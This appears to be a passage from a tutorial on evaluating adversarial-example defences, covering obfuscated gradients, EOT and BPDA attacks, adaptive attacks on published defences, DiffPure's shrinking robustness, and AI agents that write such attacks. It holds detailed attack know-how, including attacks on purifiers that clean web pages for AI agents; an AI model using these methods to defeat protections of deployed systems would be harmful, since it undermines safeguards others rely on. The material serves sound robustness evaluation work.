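A defence can also make its gradients random. One defence, by Xie and colleagues, enlarges each 299 × 299 picture to a random size of up to 330 pixels, then pads it to 331 × 331, placing it at a random position. A change that raises the loss for one size and position may lower it for another.

There are 12,528 combinations of size and position. The defence's designers tested it with an attack on a small, fixed set of them and dismissed a broader attack as "computationally impossible". But an attacker doesn't need to try every combination. Expectation over transformation (EOT) raises the average loss over random versions $t(x)$ of the picture, and estimates the gradient of that average from $k$ new samples at each step:

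$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[L(f(t(x)),y)\big]\ \approx\ \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x L\big(f(t_i(x)),y\big)$$

EOT reduced the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, even though the team counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

### Vanishing and exploding gradients

Some purifiers clean an image in a loop of many steps, and the gradient through the loop is a product with one factor per step. Over 100 steps, a gradient that shrinks by 10% per step falls to about 0.003% of its original size, while one that grows by 10% per step becomes almost 14,000 times larger.

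The attacker can avoid this problem with a change of variables. They write the picture as $x=h(z)$, where $h$ produces only pictures that the purifier leaves unchanged, so $g(h(z))=h(z)$. They then search over $z$, and the gradient no longer has to pass through the loop.

Athalye and colleagues tried this on Defense-GAN, which replaces each MNIST digit with the closest one that an image generator $G$ can produce. They looked for a $z$ that minimises

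$$\|G(z)-x\|_2^2+c\,\ell(G(z))$$

The first term keeps the new digit close to the original, the second is low when the classifier gets the new digit wrong, and $c$ sets the balance between the two. The search succeeded on every digit, and the changes were on average less than 1.5 times as large as those needed to fool an undefended classifier.

These digits would defeat a perfect version of Defense-GAN, but they fail against the real one because it finds the closest digit only approximately. It therefore changes digits that it should leave alone, which undoes the attack. A BPDA attack did better but succeeded only 45% of the time.

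Defences that run long loops are still hard to test. DiffPure is a purifier that adds noise to a picture and then removes it with an image-generating model, in about 100 steps on CIFAR-10. Computing the full gradient took too much memory, so DiffPure's designers tested it with an approximate gradient, which later researchers judged to be flawed. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) computed gradients through a shortened loop with steps five times as large. *ADBM* (2024) found even this improved test insufficient because the shortened loop doesn't give the full gradient.

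### Seven of nine defences in 2018

Athalye and colleagues applied these attacks to the defences at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks defeated six of them completely and Defense-GAN partly. These are some of the claimed accuracies, with what was left after the new attacks:

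| Defence | Dataset | Claimed | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations, such as JPEG compression | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

The 30% in the second row still counts as a complete defeat because Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training scored 47% without the encoding. The encoding made the network less robust, probably because the encoding's designers trained the network on examples from a weak attack.

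Another of the seven was a detector that measures how far an input lies from its neighbours. Its designers had attacked it without success, using a loss that included the detector's score. Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector and made adversarial examples that the classifier got wrong with high confidence. The detector passed 97% of them as harmless, compared with 98% of unaltered pictures.

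The two defences that did not obfuscate their gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and the new attacks did not reduce their accuracies below the claimed levels.

One of the 2018 results was wrong. Stochastic activation pruning switches off random parts of a network, and Athalye and colleagues reported that it had 0% accuracy under attack. Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, traced this figure to a faulty copy of the defence. The copy used a single random run instead of averaging the output over many, so it had to draw twice as many neurons as the original paper prescribed to keep clean accuracy at about 83%. This weakened the defence.

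Against the correct version of the defence, the 2018 attack reached its target label less than half the time, even after 10,000 steps. Examples transferred from the undefended network reached their target label 70% of the time. An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it, so Dhillon and Carlini suspected gradient masking. They ran the real defence forwards, took the gradient from the undefended network, and reduced accuracy to 0.1%. This result supported the 2018 conclusion, although the original evidence for it was invalid. They caught the mistake only because both teams had released their code, and they warn that BPDA often makes an attack less effective when applied carelessly.

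### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest gradient masking. In each, an attack does worse than another attack that should be no stronger.

- A one-step attack beats an iterative one. The iterative attack has probably become stuck at a local maximum.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box one. The white-box attacker has all the information that the black-box attacker has, and more.
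- An attack with an unlimited budget doesn't bring accuracy to zero. With no limit, the attacker could replace the picture with one from another class.
- Random search, with 100,000 or more samples, finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses.
- A much larger budget doesn't raise the success rate much. Every change within the smaller budget is still available.

Some of these signs were already visible in the original papers. The thermometer encoding paper reported 80% accuracy under its white-box attack but only 67% under a transferred attack. In the Defense-GAN paper, an attack with no limit on the size of the change fooled the strongest model less than 5% of the time.

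Carlini and colleagues turned these signs into a checklist in 2019 and added ways to find the fault. They recommend comparing attacks image by image, because a white-box attack with a higher overall success rate can still fail on images where a black-box attack succeeds. Those images may have something in common that explains the failure. For random search, they suggest trying a few hundred thousand samples on each of about a hundred images.

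The checklist also covers whether the attack ran for long enough. If doubling the number of steps finds more adversarial examples, the first run was too short. White-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at 8/255 generally settle within 100 to 1,000 steps, but some defences have required a million. For a random defence, the evaluator can fix the randomness at one value and attack again. If the attack still fails, the attack itself is probably at fault, since the randomness can no longer be stopping it. The same is true if the attack fails after the evaluator removes the defence entirely.

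Recent papers do run such checks. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (November 2026) attacked purifiers that clean web pages for AI agents. Continuing the attack to 180 steps, with an extra restart, lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points for one purifier and 15 points for another, so the original attack on the second had stopped too early. The test used only 20 pages, and the uncertainty range for the larger drop is 2.5 to 30 points. Raising the perturbation budget to 128/255 left the two purifiers with 30% and 35% accuracy. An attacker with that budget can turn any page plain grey, so these figures are reassuring about the attack only if guessing would give similar accuracy.

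### Masking by accident

Gradient masking can appear in a standard method that nobody designed to hide anything. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained networks on CIFAR-100 with the same settings and different random starting values. Two of the runs gave these accuracies:

| Run | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
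|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Unstable | 55.9% | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

Someone who chose between the two networks by clean accuracy and PGD would pick the unstable one, which is about half as robust under AutoAttack. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reveals the problem. It also does slightly better than PGD on the regular network, but this means little because ten-step PGD is a weak test. Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable only if the gap was at least 8 points.

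By that standard, 7 out of 10 runs with these settings were unstable. TRADES has a weight that sets how much the loss for adversarial inputs counts in training. With a third of that weight, all 10 runs were unstable, and with twice the weight, none were. Evaluating one trained network therefore gives little information about other networks trained the same way.

They also used a measure of how far PGD was from finishing when it stopped at the image $x^k$:

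$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x^k)=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big\langle x+\delta-x^k,\ \nabla_x L(\theta,x^k,y)\big\rangle$$

This first-order stationary condition (FOSC) is the amount by which the loss could still rise within the budget if its slope stayed the same. If a pixel is 6 levels short of its limit and the loss rises by 0.01 per level, that pixel contributes 0.06. A pixel at its limit in the direction that raises the loss contributes nothing. In the unstable run, FOSC changed sharply during training while accuracy under PGD barely moved, so a trainer can use FOSC to spot masking that PGD accuracy would not show.

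### Plant an adversarial example

Warning signs appear only if the evaluator happens to run a second attack that does better. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues proposed a more direct test in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. They alter the defended network so that every test picture is certain to have an adversarial example, and then run the original attack to see whether it finds one. For each picture, the test works as follows:

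1. Draw 999 random points from inside the budget around the picture, and one point from a corner of the allowed region, where every pixel has changed by the full budget.
2. Keep the whole network except its last layer, and train a new last layer with two labels, one for the picture and the inner points and the other for the corner point.
3. Check that the new classifier labels all of these points correctly. The corner point is then an adversarial example for the picture.
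4. Run the original attack on the new classifier and record whether it finds any change within the budget that flips the label.

The attack's score is the share of pictures on which it succeeds, and it must score at least 0.95 to pass. The evaluator also runs a random attack with about as many tries for comparison. If the random attack also succeeds on most pictures, the test is too easy to be informative. The evaluator can make the test harder by adding inner points or by moving the classifier's boundary closer to the corner point.

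The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed the test. Researchers had already broken nine of the 11, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. One of these two was a defence by Sarkar and colleagues, whose attack scored 0.04 on the test. The network had changed during the attack because some of its layers kept updating their internal statistics. Freezing those layers and raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 gave a perfect test score, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

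The other was a detector by Yang and colleagues. The test for detectors has two versions. The planted example escapes the detector in one and sets it off in the other. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one version by luck but should fail the other. The original attack scored 0.26 on one version and 0.63 on the other. A new attack that took the detector into account scored 0.99 and lowered the defence's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

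An attack with a low score can still break a defence. Four of the improved attacks broke defences but failed the test, which suggests that even stronger attacks on those defences exist.

### Look inside the attack

A failed test tells the evaluator that something is wrong with an attack, but not what. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, defined six measurements that point to the fault and, in most cases, to a repair:

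| What the evaluator observes | Repair |
|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or the software can't compute it | BPDA |
| Tiny random changes to the picture alter the loss by 10% or more on average | EOT |
| The last image fails, but an earlier one fooled the classifier | Keep the best image |
| The last 10 steps account for 1% or more of the total improvement in the loss | More steps or a larger step size |
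| The image fools a stand-in model but not the defence | Attack the complete defence |
| The attack fails with an unlimited budget | Change the loss |

The repairs sharply lowered the accuracy of seven defences that had been easy to overrate, in tests on 100 images each. For an ensemble of networks trained to disagree, running PGD for 100 steps instead of 10 reduced accuracy from 48% to 0%. The accuracy of defensive distillation, which trains a network to give extremely confident answers, fell from 95% to 1% once the attack used the network's raw scores. The accuracy of a defence based on JPEG compression fell from 74% to 1%.

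The third fault in the table, which Cinà and colleagues also noted, can cause many successful attacks to be counted as failures. In the original test of one defence that randomly transforms its inputs, PGD found an adversarial example for 33% of the images but returned a failure. Pintor and colleagues found this bug in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries.

None of the indicators gave an alarm for an undefended network or for an adversarially trained one with 48% accuracy, so a sound evaluation can pass. But six other well-regarded robust networks, including Carmon and colleagues', triggered the last indicator. On Carmon's network, an attack with no budget limit failed on three or four of the ten pictures tried. Pintor and colleagues call these evaluations unreliable. That may be too strong, because an attack can get stuck when it moves far from the picture and still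 work well within 8 levels of it. The alarm is a good reason to try another loss, but it doesn't measure how much the accuracy would fall.

It is also easy to read too much into measurements taken during an attack. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded every step of PGD on small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. Two adversarially trained networks had similar average losses at the end of the attack, 0.388 and 0.440, but their robust accuracies at a budget of 0.2 were 8.35% and 68.24%. Durgule concludes that loss curves don't reliably separate strong defences from weak ones.

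The loss curves come from attacks with a budget of 0.1, where the networks' robust accuracies were 73.0% and 75.3%, so similar curves are about what one would expect. Durgule claims that the number of steps before the first error separates the two networks much better, but for the same reason this claim needs testing at the larger budget.

Durgule measured how closely the gradients at successive steps pointed the same way, on a scale where 1 means identical directions. At the first step, the average was 0.758 for the network trained at the smaller budget and 0.198 for the other, which was more robust under PGD. Li and colleagues treat poorly aligned gradients as a sign of masking. Either strong adversarial training can produce such gradients without masking, or the second network was masking its gradients and PGD overstated its robustness. Durgule ran no black-box attack that could distinguish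 between these explanations.

### Flawed evaluations that pass

Two of the thirteen evaluations that Zimmermann and colleagues examined passed their planted-example test despite being wrong. In one, by Sen and colleagues, the attack tried to move each picture away from the label the classifier had given it, rather than from the correct label. When the classifier had already mislabelled a picture, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The test can't detect this error, because the altered classifier always labels the original picture correctly. For the other evaluation, the test was too easy, because random guessing found the planted example more than 75% of the time.

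Other checks can also miss a failed attack. It is usually a good sign when a black-box attack does no better than a white-box one, but Carlini and colleagues note that random defences can also make black-box attacks fail, so both may fail. They describe their checklist as "neither necessary nor sufficient" because a useless defence could satisfy every item and some of the strongest defences don't.

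Passing every check rules out only some known faults in the attack. According to Pintor and colleagues, researchers found that the reported accuracies of thirteen more defences published after the checklist were too high.

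## Attack the particular defence

An attack can pass every check and still be unsuited to the defence under test. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* compared two attackers on 60 web pages that an AI agent had to read. The first attacker did not know how the agent cleaned its pages. The second did, and used an adaptive attack, which is one designed with knowledge of the particular defence. When the agent compressed the pages as JPEG images, its accuracy was 40.0% against the first attacker and 8.3% against the second. When it added random noise, its accuracy was 39.6% against the first and 12.1% against the second.

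### Why a fixed set of attacks cannot settle a claim

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) proposed an informal "no-free-lunch" rule that for any given attack, there is a possible defence that stops it but is not robust.

It is easy to design a defence that blocks standard attacks without making the network less vulnerable. Rounding an undefended network's output scores to whole numbers stops PGD and the gradient attacks in AutoAttack. It also hides many of the small gains that Square Attack relies on, since a change that cuts the correct class's lead from 5.3 to 4.9 may look like no change. An attacker only has to remove the rounding step, attack the original network and send the results to the rounded one.

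Designers can also make a defence's gradients unreliable by accident. One defence used an ensemble of networks with error-correcting codes, so that a few wrong networks could not change the answer. Its code took the exponential of each score and then the logarithm. These steps cancel out in exact arithmetic but make the gradients unstable on a computer. Tramèr and colleagues removed them, aimed at each wrong label in turn, and reduced accuracy from a claimed 57% to 5%. The defence's paper had also claimed nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, where an attacker can turn every picture plain grey and no classifier can do better than guessing.

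AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks too. Its designers tested it on four of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied. It only partly succeeded against two of them, while the adaptive attacks broke both completely. It also can't be applied directly to detectors. Copying an adaptive attack from an earlier paper has the same weakness, because that attack was adapted to a different defence.

### How to design an adaptive attack

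The attacker starts by reading the paper and the source code to find the part the defence depends on. Even a complicated defence often depends on only a few of its parts. One classifier combined several image-generating networks, scored each class by adding up four terms, and rejected inputs with unusual scores. Its designers attacked the whole system at once and failed even with large budgets. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that only one of the four terms influenced the scores much. They attacked that term, kept the scores similar to those of ordinary pictures to avoid rejection, and reduced accuracy to 1% on CIFAR-10.

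Next the attacker writes a loss that covers the whole system, including any cleaning step or detector, but leaves out unnecessary requirements. One defence had a separate detector for each label and used only the detector for the label that the classifier had chosen. Its designers attacked it by trying to fool all the detectors at once. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked one wrong label at a time and tried to fool only the classifier and that label's detector, which reduced accuracy from 30% to 11%.

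The loss should also be consistent, meaning that a higher value always means a stronger attack. Cross-entropy isn't. Suppose there are three labels and the attacker compares two altered pictures:

| | Correct label | Second label | Third label | Cross-entropy | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.92 | right |
| Picture 2 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.80 | wrong |

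An attack that maximises cross-entropy selects picture 1, which doesn't fool the classifier, over picture 2, which does. A better loss is the highest probability assigned to any wrong label minus the probability assigned to the correct one. This loss is −0.10 for picture 1 and +0.10 for picture 2, and it is positive only when the classifier errs.

Finally, the attack should be as close to plain gradient descent as possible, because every extra component is another place for a mistake. One detector accepted an input only if random noise left its predicted label unchanged and an attack could quickly push it across a decision boundary. Its designers tried to evade both tests with a loss that had four weighted terms, two of which had no usable gradient. Tramèr and colleagues made an adversarial example that the model misclassified with high confidence, and searched along the line between it and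 the original image for a point that passed both tests. This reduced accuracy to below 1%.

If the attack fails, the attacker looks at how the loss behaved, makes a new guess about why it failed and tries again. Tramèr and colleagues complain that earlier papers printed only the final, successful attack, so readers could not learn how it was found.

### Thirteen defences in 2020

Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from recent leading conferences and circumvented all of them. Most of the defences' papers already included an adaptive attack. Almost no defence papers had one in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. The new attacks needed only existing techniques, which the original evaluations had mostly used badly.

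These are some of the results on CIFAR-10. The budgets differ between rows.

| Defence | Claimed | Measured | What the new attack did |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | 50.0% | 0.16% | Estimated slopes over a wider region |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | 5% | Removed unstable steps, targeted each label |
| Diverse ensemble | 48% | 0% | Larger steps, more steps, restarts, a second attack |
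| Detector for each label | 30% | 11% | Fooled only the detector that mattered |
| Mixup inference | 57% | 43.9% | Averaged over the defence's randomness |

The team chose the thirteen defences for their variety of ideas, not at random, so the result doesn't mean that every defence of the time was broken. But they reported every defence they had initially selected, and the designers of twelve confirmed the findings. Not every defence fell to zero accuracy. Mixup inference, which averages predictions over blends of the input with other pictures, kept about the same accuracy as the adversarially trained network underneath it (42.5%), so it had added very little.

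#### A network with deliberate jumps

k-Winners-Take-All keeps the largest signals in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture can alter which signals survive, so the output jumps. Its designers intended this to make gradients useless. They claimed 13.1% accuracy under attack for an ordinary network with this change and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one.

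Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps, ten times as many as the defence's designers had used. The loss jumped up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then moved a picture in a random direction, by at most 0.1% of the brightness range, and plotted the correct label's lead over the other labels. The lead alternated between flat stretches and jumps. A gradient describes only the flat stretch on which it is taken, so the attack could not use it to find which direction raised the loss over a useful distance.

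So they measured the slope over a larger area. At each step they applied 20,000 random changes to the picture, with a typical size of 8 levels out of 255, and estimated from the results which direction raised the loss on average. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one, which would have been more robust without the defence. This took about two million evaluations of the network per picture, 400 times the limit for Square Attack in AutoAttack.

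#### A detector that adds noise

*The Odds are Odd*, a 2019 defence, assumes that noise disturbs adversarial examples more than ordinary pictures. If the classifier gives picture $x$ the label $y$, and $z_i$ is its score for label $i$, the detector adds random noise $\eta$ many times and computes

$$\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[z_i(x+\eta)-z_y(x+\eta)\big]-\big[z_i(x)-z_y(x)\big]$$

This is the average amount by which noise shrinks the lead of $y$ over label $i$. The detector rejects the picture if this amount exceeds a threshold for any label.

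Suppose an ordinary picture's label leads by 4 without noise and by 3 with it, so the lead shrinks by 1. An attack that looks for the smallest successful change stops just past the boundary, where the new label might lead by 0.1 without noise and trail by 3 with it, a fall of 3.1. PGD pushes the loss as high as it can, so its label might lead by 20 without noise and by 12 with it, a fall of 8. With a threshold of 2, the detector would catch both attacks. Its designers claimed a detection rate of 71.4% in the setting that Tramèr and colleagues tested.

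The attacker needs an adversarial example with an ordinary lead. Tramèr and colleagues took an unaltered picture $x_t$ from another class and looked for an allowed change to $x$ that gave it the same scores:

$$\min_{x'}\ \|z(x')-z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

The classifier mislabelled every picture altered in this way, and the detector caught only 17% of them. When the attack also averaged its loss over the noise, the detector caught none, which was below its false-alarm rate on unaltered pictures. The detector's designers had tried the same averaging with PGD's usual loss, but the resulting examples were still suspiciously confident. Averaging helped much more when the loss was suited to the detector.

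### Graph classifiers had the same problem

Some classifiers work on graphs. For example, one might assign research papers to topics using each paper's text and the citations between papers. An attacker can add or remove links instead of altering pixels.

Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2022), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, surveyed 49 defences and found that almost none had faced an adaptive attack. Researchers typically attacked an undefended classifier and reused the altered graph on the defended one. The team picked seven popular defences of different kinds before running any experiments. They then tuned these in the defenders' favour and attacked each one directly.

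Their adaptive attacks lowered measured robustness by 40% on average, and almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended classifier. In tests where the attacker targeted the whole test set, the team measured robustness as how far a defence's accuracy stayed above that of a model that ignores the links, across a range of attack budgets. If that model gets 70% right and a defence falls from 80% to 76%, the margin shrinks from 10 points to 6, so measured robustness falls by 40% while accuracy falls by only 4 points.

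One defence, SVD-GCN, did collapse in accuracy. It replaces the table of links $A$ with a simplified version, $\mathrm{LRA}(A)$, that keeps only the main patterns. The simplification removes most of the links that a standard attack adds, and its gradients are unstable. Mujkanovic and colleagues approximated its effect on a set of changes $\Delta$ by

$$\mathrm{LRA}(A+\Delta)\ \approx\ \mathrm{LRA}(A)+\Delta\circ W$$

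Here $W$ weights each possible link by how well it fits the main patterns, and $\circ$ multiplies the tables entry by entry. The simplification preserves links with a high weight, so the attack concentrates its allowed changes on them. Changes equal to 5% of the links in a standard citation graph reduced accuracy to 9%.

The first working attack on SVD-GCN took about three days, and the first on another defence took about half an hour. Attacks made for one defence also worked fairly well on others, so the team published the altered graphs from these attacks as a quick test for new defences. They warn that SVD-GCN would have partly passed this test if nobody had yet written the attack for it.

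### One purifier's score from 2022 to 2026

DiffPure, the noise-based purifier described earlier, initially achieved 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022). This was 5.4 points above the best adversarially trained network of the same design that used no extra data.

"Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification" reports a serious effort to attack its own defence. It ran AutoAttack on the purifier and classifier together, averaging over 20 random purifications. It computed approximate gradients with the adjoint method, which saves memory by reconstructing the purifier's steps from a second equation. The reconstruction depends on the accuracy of the numerical solver.

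The method of computing gradients made a large difference. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim found that PGD left 74.38% accuracy with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with gradients computed directly through a shortened version of the purifier. AutoAttack, the standard test, left 63.60% with the direct gradients, so it was much weaker than PGD on this defence.

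Many earlier purifiers had been tested only against BPDA, which computes gradients as if the purifier returned its input unchanged. DiffPure's accuracy under BPDA was 81.45%. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), BPDA works for JPEG compression and simple blurring because they barely alter an unattacked picture. Diffusion purifiers change such pictures more, so BPDA's gradient is wrong for them. With the better gradients, the accuracy of GDMP, another diffusion purifier, fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06%, and that of DISCO, a different kind of purifier, fell from 47.18% to zero.

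Two later tests of DiffPure computed gradients through the full purifier. *DiffAttack* (2023) did so one segment at a time to save memory, and added a loss on the partly cleaned pictures. It reduced accuracy to 46.88%, nearly the same as Lee and Kim's figure. *ADBM* used more steps and more random samples, and measured 45.83% accuracy for a version of DiffPure. That version had originally scored 71.29%, and scored 51.13% under Lee and Kim's method.

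#### When the randomness pulls in different directions

Averaging gradients over random purifications works well if the same change fools most of them, but if fooling half of them takes a brighter pixel and fooling the other half takes a darker one, the gradients cancel. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, therefore looked for the largest group of purifications that a single change could fool and gave that group more weight. Their attack left DiffPure with 42.54% accuracy on average, compared with 52.73% under their version of PGD.

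They also questioned what to count. A random defence gives an attacker a new chance with every attempt. If a picture fools it with probability $p$ each time, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^{10}$$

For $p=0.05$ this is 40%. Wang and colleagues counted a picture as safe only if the classifier was right all ten times, and DiffPure's accuracy fell to 22.66%. Part of this fall has nothing to do with the attack, since DiffPure was right 90.98% of the time on average on unaltered pictures, but only 76.56% of them were classified correctly all ten times. The ten-attempt figure suits a spam filter, where the sender can try again, but it is too harsh for a system that sees each input once.

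Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, then found faults in the gradient code of earlier tests, including a rounding error that made the attack use slightly different time steps from the purifier. With their corrected code, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 17.19% over ten attempts. They also tried a fairer way to run the defence, purifying each picture ten times and taking a majority vote, which kept accuracy at 39.45%.

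The two teams disagree about why DiffHammer works. Kassis and colleagues argue that accurate gradients are enough and that choosing among purifications only hinders the attack. Their GDMP results support this: under majority vote, the ordinary attack left 16.8% accuracy and DiffHammer left 25.39%. On DiffPure the majority-vote results were nearly equal, but over ten attempts DiffHammer left 10.16% accuracy, 7 points less than the ordinary attack. Kassis and colleagues attribute that gap to chance, although it amounts to 18 of the 256 pictures. An evaluator should probably run both attacks.

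| Test of DiffPure at 8/255 | Accuracy | How the test counts a picture |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, adjoint gradients (2022) | 70.64% | One purification |
| PGD, shortened purifier (2023) | 46.84% | One purification |
| DiffAttack (2023) | 46.88% | One purification |
| Full gradients, more steps (2024) | 45.83% | One purification |
| DiffHammer (2024) | 42.54% | Average of ten |
| AutoAttack, corrected gradients | 39.45% | Majority of ten |
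| AutoAttack, corrected gradients | 17.19% | Right in all ten |

The tests used classifiers of two sizes, and several used only 256 or 512 pictures, so differences of one or two points mean little. The large drop in 2023 came from better gradients and a better choice of attack, and much of the later drop came from counting repeated attempts. Even with the majority vote, DiffPure is less accurate than Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network, which keeps 44% accuracy under AutoAttack. DiffPure had appeared to overtake adversarial training, but it now looks weaker than this early example of it.

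#### Changes outside the usual budget

Kassis and colleagues also wrote an attack that makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, which the purifier's noise masks less easily than fine detail. DiffPure's accuracy under this attack was about 3% on CIFAR-10, even with a majority vote over 128 purifications. This figure does not belong in the table, because the attack limits the change by a perceptual distance instead of 8 levels per pixel. An adversarially trained classifier did no better, at 0.78%.

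*TARO* (May 2026) found that the smooth attack reduced the accuracy of two standard diffusion purifiers to 0.0%, and reported that its own new purifier held up substantially better. Each attack took so much computation that the test covered only 64 pictures, with results averaged over three trials. The new purifier is roughly where DiffPure was in 2022, in that its designers have attacked it in good faith with the tools they had enough computation to run.

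#### A score that was too good

MimicDiffusion, a more recent purifier, starts from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the image it generates. The MimicDiffusion paper reported 92.67% accuracy under adaptive attack on CIFAR-10. That figure should have aroused suspicion, because the leading adversarially trained network scores under 74% and the estimated ceiling is about 90%.

The attacker can influence the output only through the guidance, which is itself a gradient. An attack therefore needs the gradient of a gradient, which standard software does not compute unless the user turns it on. Kassis and colleagues concluded that the original attack had no meaningful gradient to follow. When they corrected the calculation, MimicDiffusion's accuracy was 25.78% under a majority vote of 128 purifications, and only 2.73% of pictures were classified correctly in all 128. The majority-vote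 figure is the better comparison with the claimed accuracy, and it is 67 points lower.

### Whether AI agents can do the work

Tramèr and colleagues insisted that no automated tool could replace an attack designed by hand. They meant tools such as AutoAttack, which run the same procedure on every defence. An AI agent that reads a defence's paper, studies its code and writes a new attack is a different kind of tool.

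*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests this ability by giving an agent a defence's paper and code and requiring it to produce adversarial images that defeat the defence. Scoring needs no human judge, since anyone can run the defence on the images and count the errors. The test has 51 implementations of defences from real research code and 24 from a self-study course, with code rewritten to be easy to analyse.

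In the March 2025 version, an agent using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the real defences. The best agent on the real defences broke 21% of them and 54% of the exercises. Showing the agents a published attack on the same defence did not help much, so their main difficulty was probably making an attack work on messy code. In the version published at ICML, a machine-learning conference, an ensemble broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the exercises. All these scores are from models of 2025 or earlier. Agents have since become much better at long programming tasks, so the scores are a poor guide to what an agent can do at the end of 2026.

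Many defences are also hard to attack, by hand or with an agent, simply because their code doesn't run. The benchmark team selected 211 papers with public code and managed to run the defences from only 46 of them. Most of the others still didn't run after a few hours' work, because of outdated libraries or missing instructions.

If capable agents make adaptive attacks easy to run, a defender will have little excuse for reporting only AutoAttack results. Readers could reasonably expect the defender to release working code and trained parameters, the instructions given to the agents, the computation they used, and every attack they tried, including the failures. The defender should also show how often the same agents break similar defences that are known to be weak, because an agent's failure is little reassurance if it breaks only one in five of those.

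Attacks that take little effort also create a new way to overfit. A designer could revise a defence until a particular agent stopped breaking it, and the final version might be robust or might only stop that agent's attacks. Someone else should therefore run the last round of attacks, with agents the designer has not used. Agents also do not remove the computing time needed to run an attack, which led TARO's evaluators to stop at 64 pictures.

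### When to stop

Tramèr and colleagues' attack on the diverse ensemble shows how easily an evaluator can stop too early. PGD with larger steps reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%. Using 250 steps reduced it to 10%, and repeating the attack three times reduced it to 7%. An evaluator who stopped there could have reported a small gain in robustness, but a different attack on the remaining images reduced accuracy to zero.

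A simple calculation shows what failed attacks are worth. Let $\pi$ be the probability, before any testing, that a defence's claimed accuracy is badly wrong. Let $q$ be the probability that all the attacks would miss the problem if it existed. If the attacks fail, the probability that the claim is badly wrong becomes

$$\frac{\pi q}{\pi q+(1-\pi)}$$

Given the record of published defences, suppose the prior probability $\pi$ that a defence is weak is 0.9. If the defence survives one attack that misses half of weak defences, this probability falls to 82%. Surviving ten such attacks would lower it to below 1% if their failures were independent, since the probability $q$ that all ten miss a weak defence would be $0.5^{10}$. But if all ten use the same faulty gradient, they succeed or fail together, so $q$ is still 0.5 and the probability that the defence is weak stays at 82%.

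The number of attacks therefore matters much less than whether they could fail for different reasons. Lee and Kim's attack and DiffAttack used different methods but left DiffPure with almost the same accuracy, which suggested that there was little left to find. Later tests still found gradient errors and a better way to handle the defence's randomness. A useful set includes an attack that doesn't use gradients, attacks transferred from a similar but simpler model, and an attack written by people who did not design the defence. Each should also succeed on a copy of the defence with a known weakness, such as the planted adversarial examples described earlier.

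A defence may be unbroken only because nobody has tried hard to break it. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) notes that no published adaptive attack has defeated DiffuseDef or MaskPure, the two main diffusion purifiers for text. The survey calls this an unaddressed gap and predicts that the attacks on image purifiers will carry over straightforwardly. By contrast, nine years of attacks on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network have lowered its accuracy by only about two points, which is good evidence that the figure is close to the worst case.

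Mujkanovic and colleagues argue that the people who propose a defence should bear the burden of proof and put reasonable effort into breaking it. A sensible minimum is to continue until several attacks that are likely to fail in different ways give similar accuracies and more computation no longer lowers them, and then to give outsiders everything they need to attack the defence themselves. Designers who can't get that far should report their figure as an upper limit on accuracy and say where they stopped searching.

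## Find the uncertainty and the weak cases behind the average

Evaluators often test purifiers on only a few hundred images. *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024), for example, uses 512 CIFAR-10 images, as the DiffPure paper did. A defence that gets half of them right under attack might score several percentage points higher or lower on another 512. Even a precise average can hide a class of images on which the defence usually fails.

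### Sampling error

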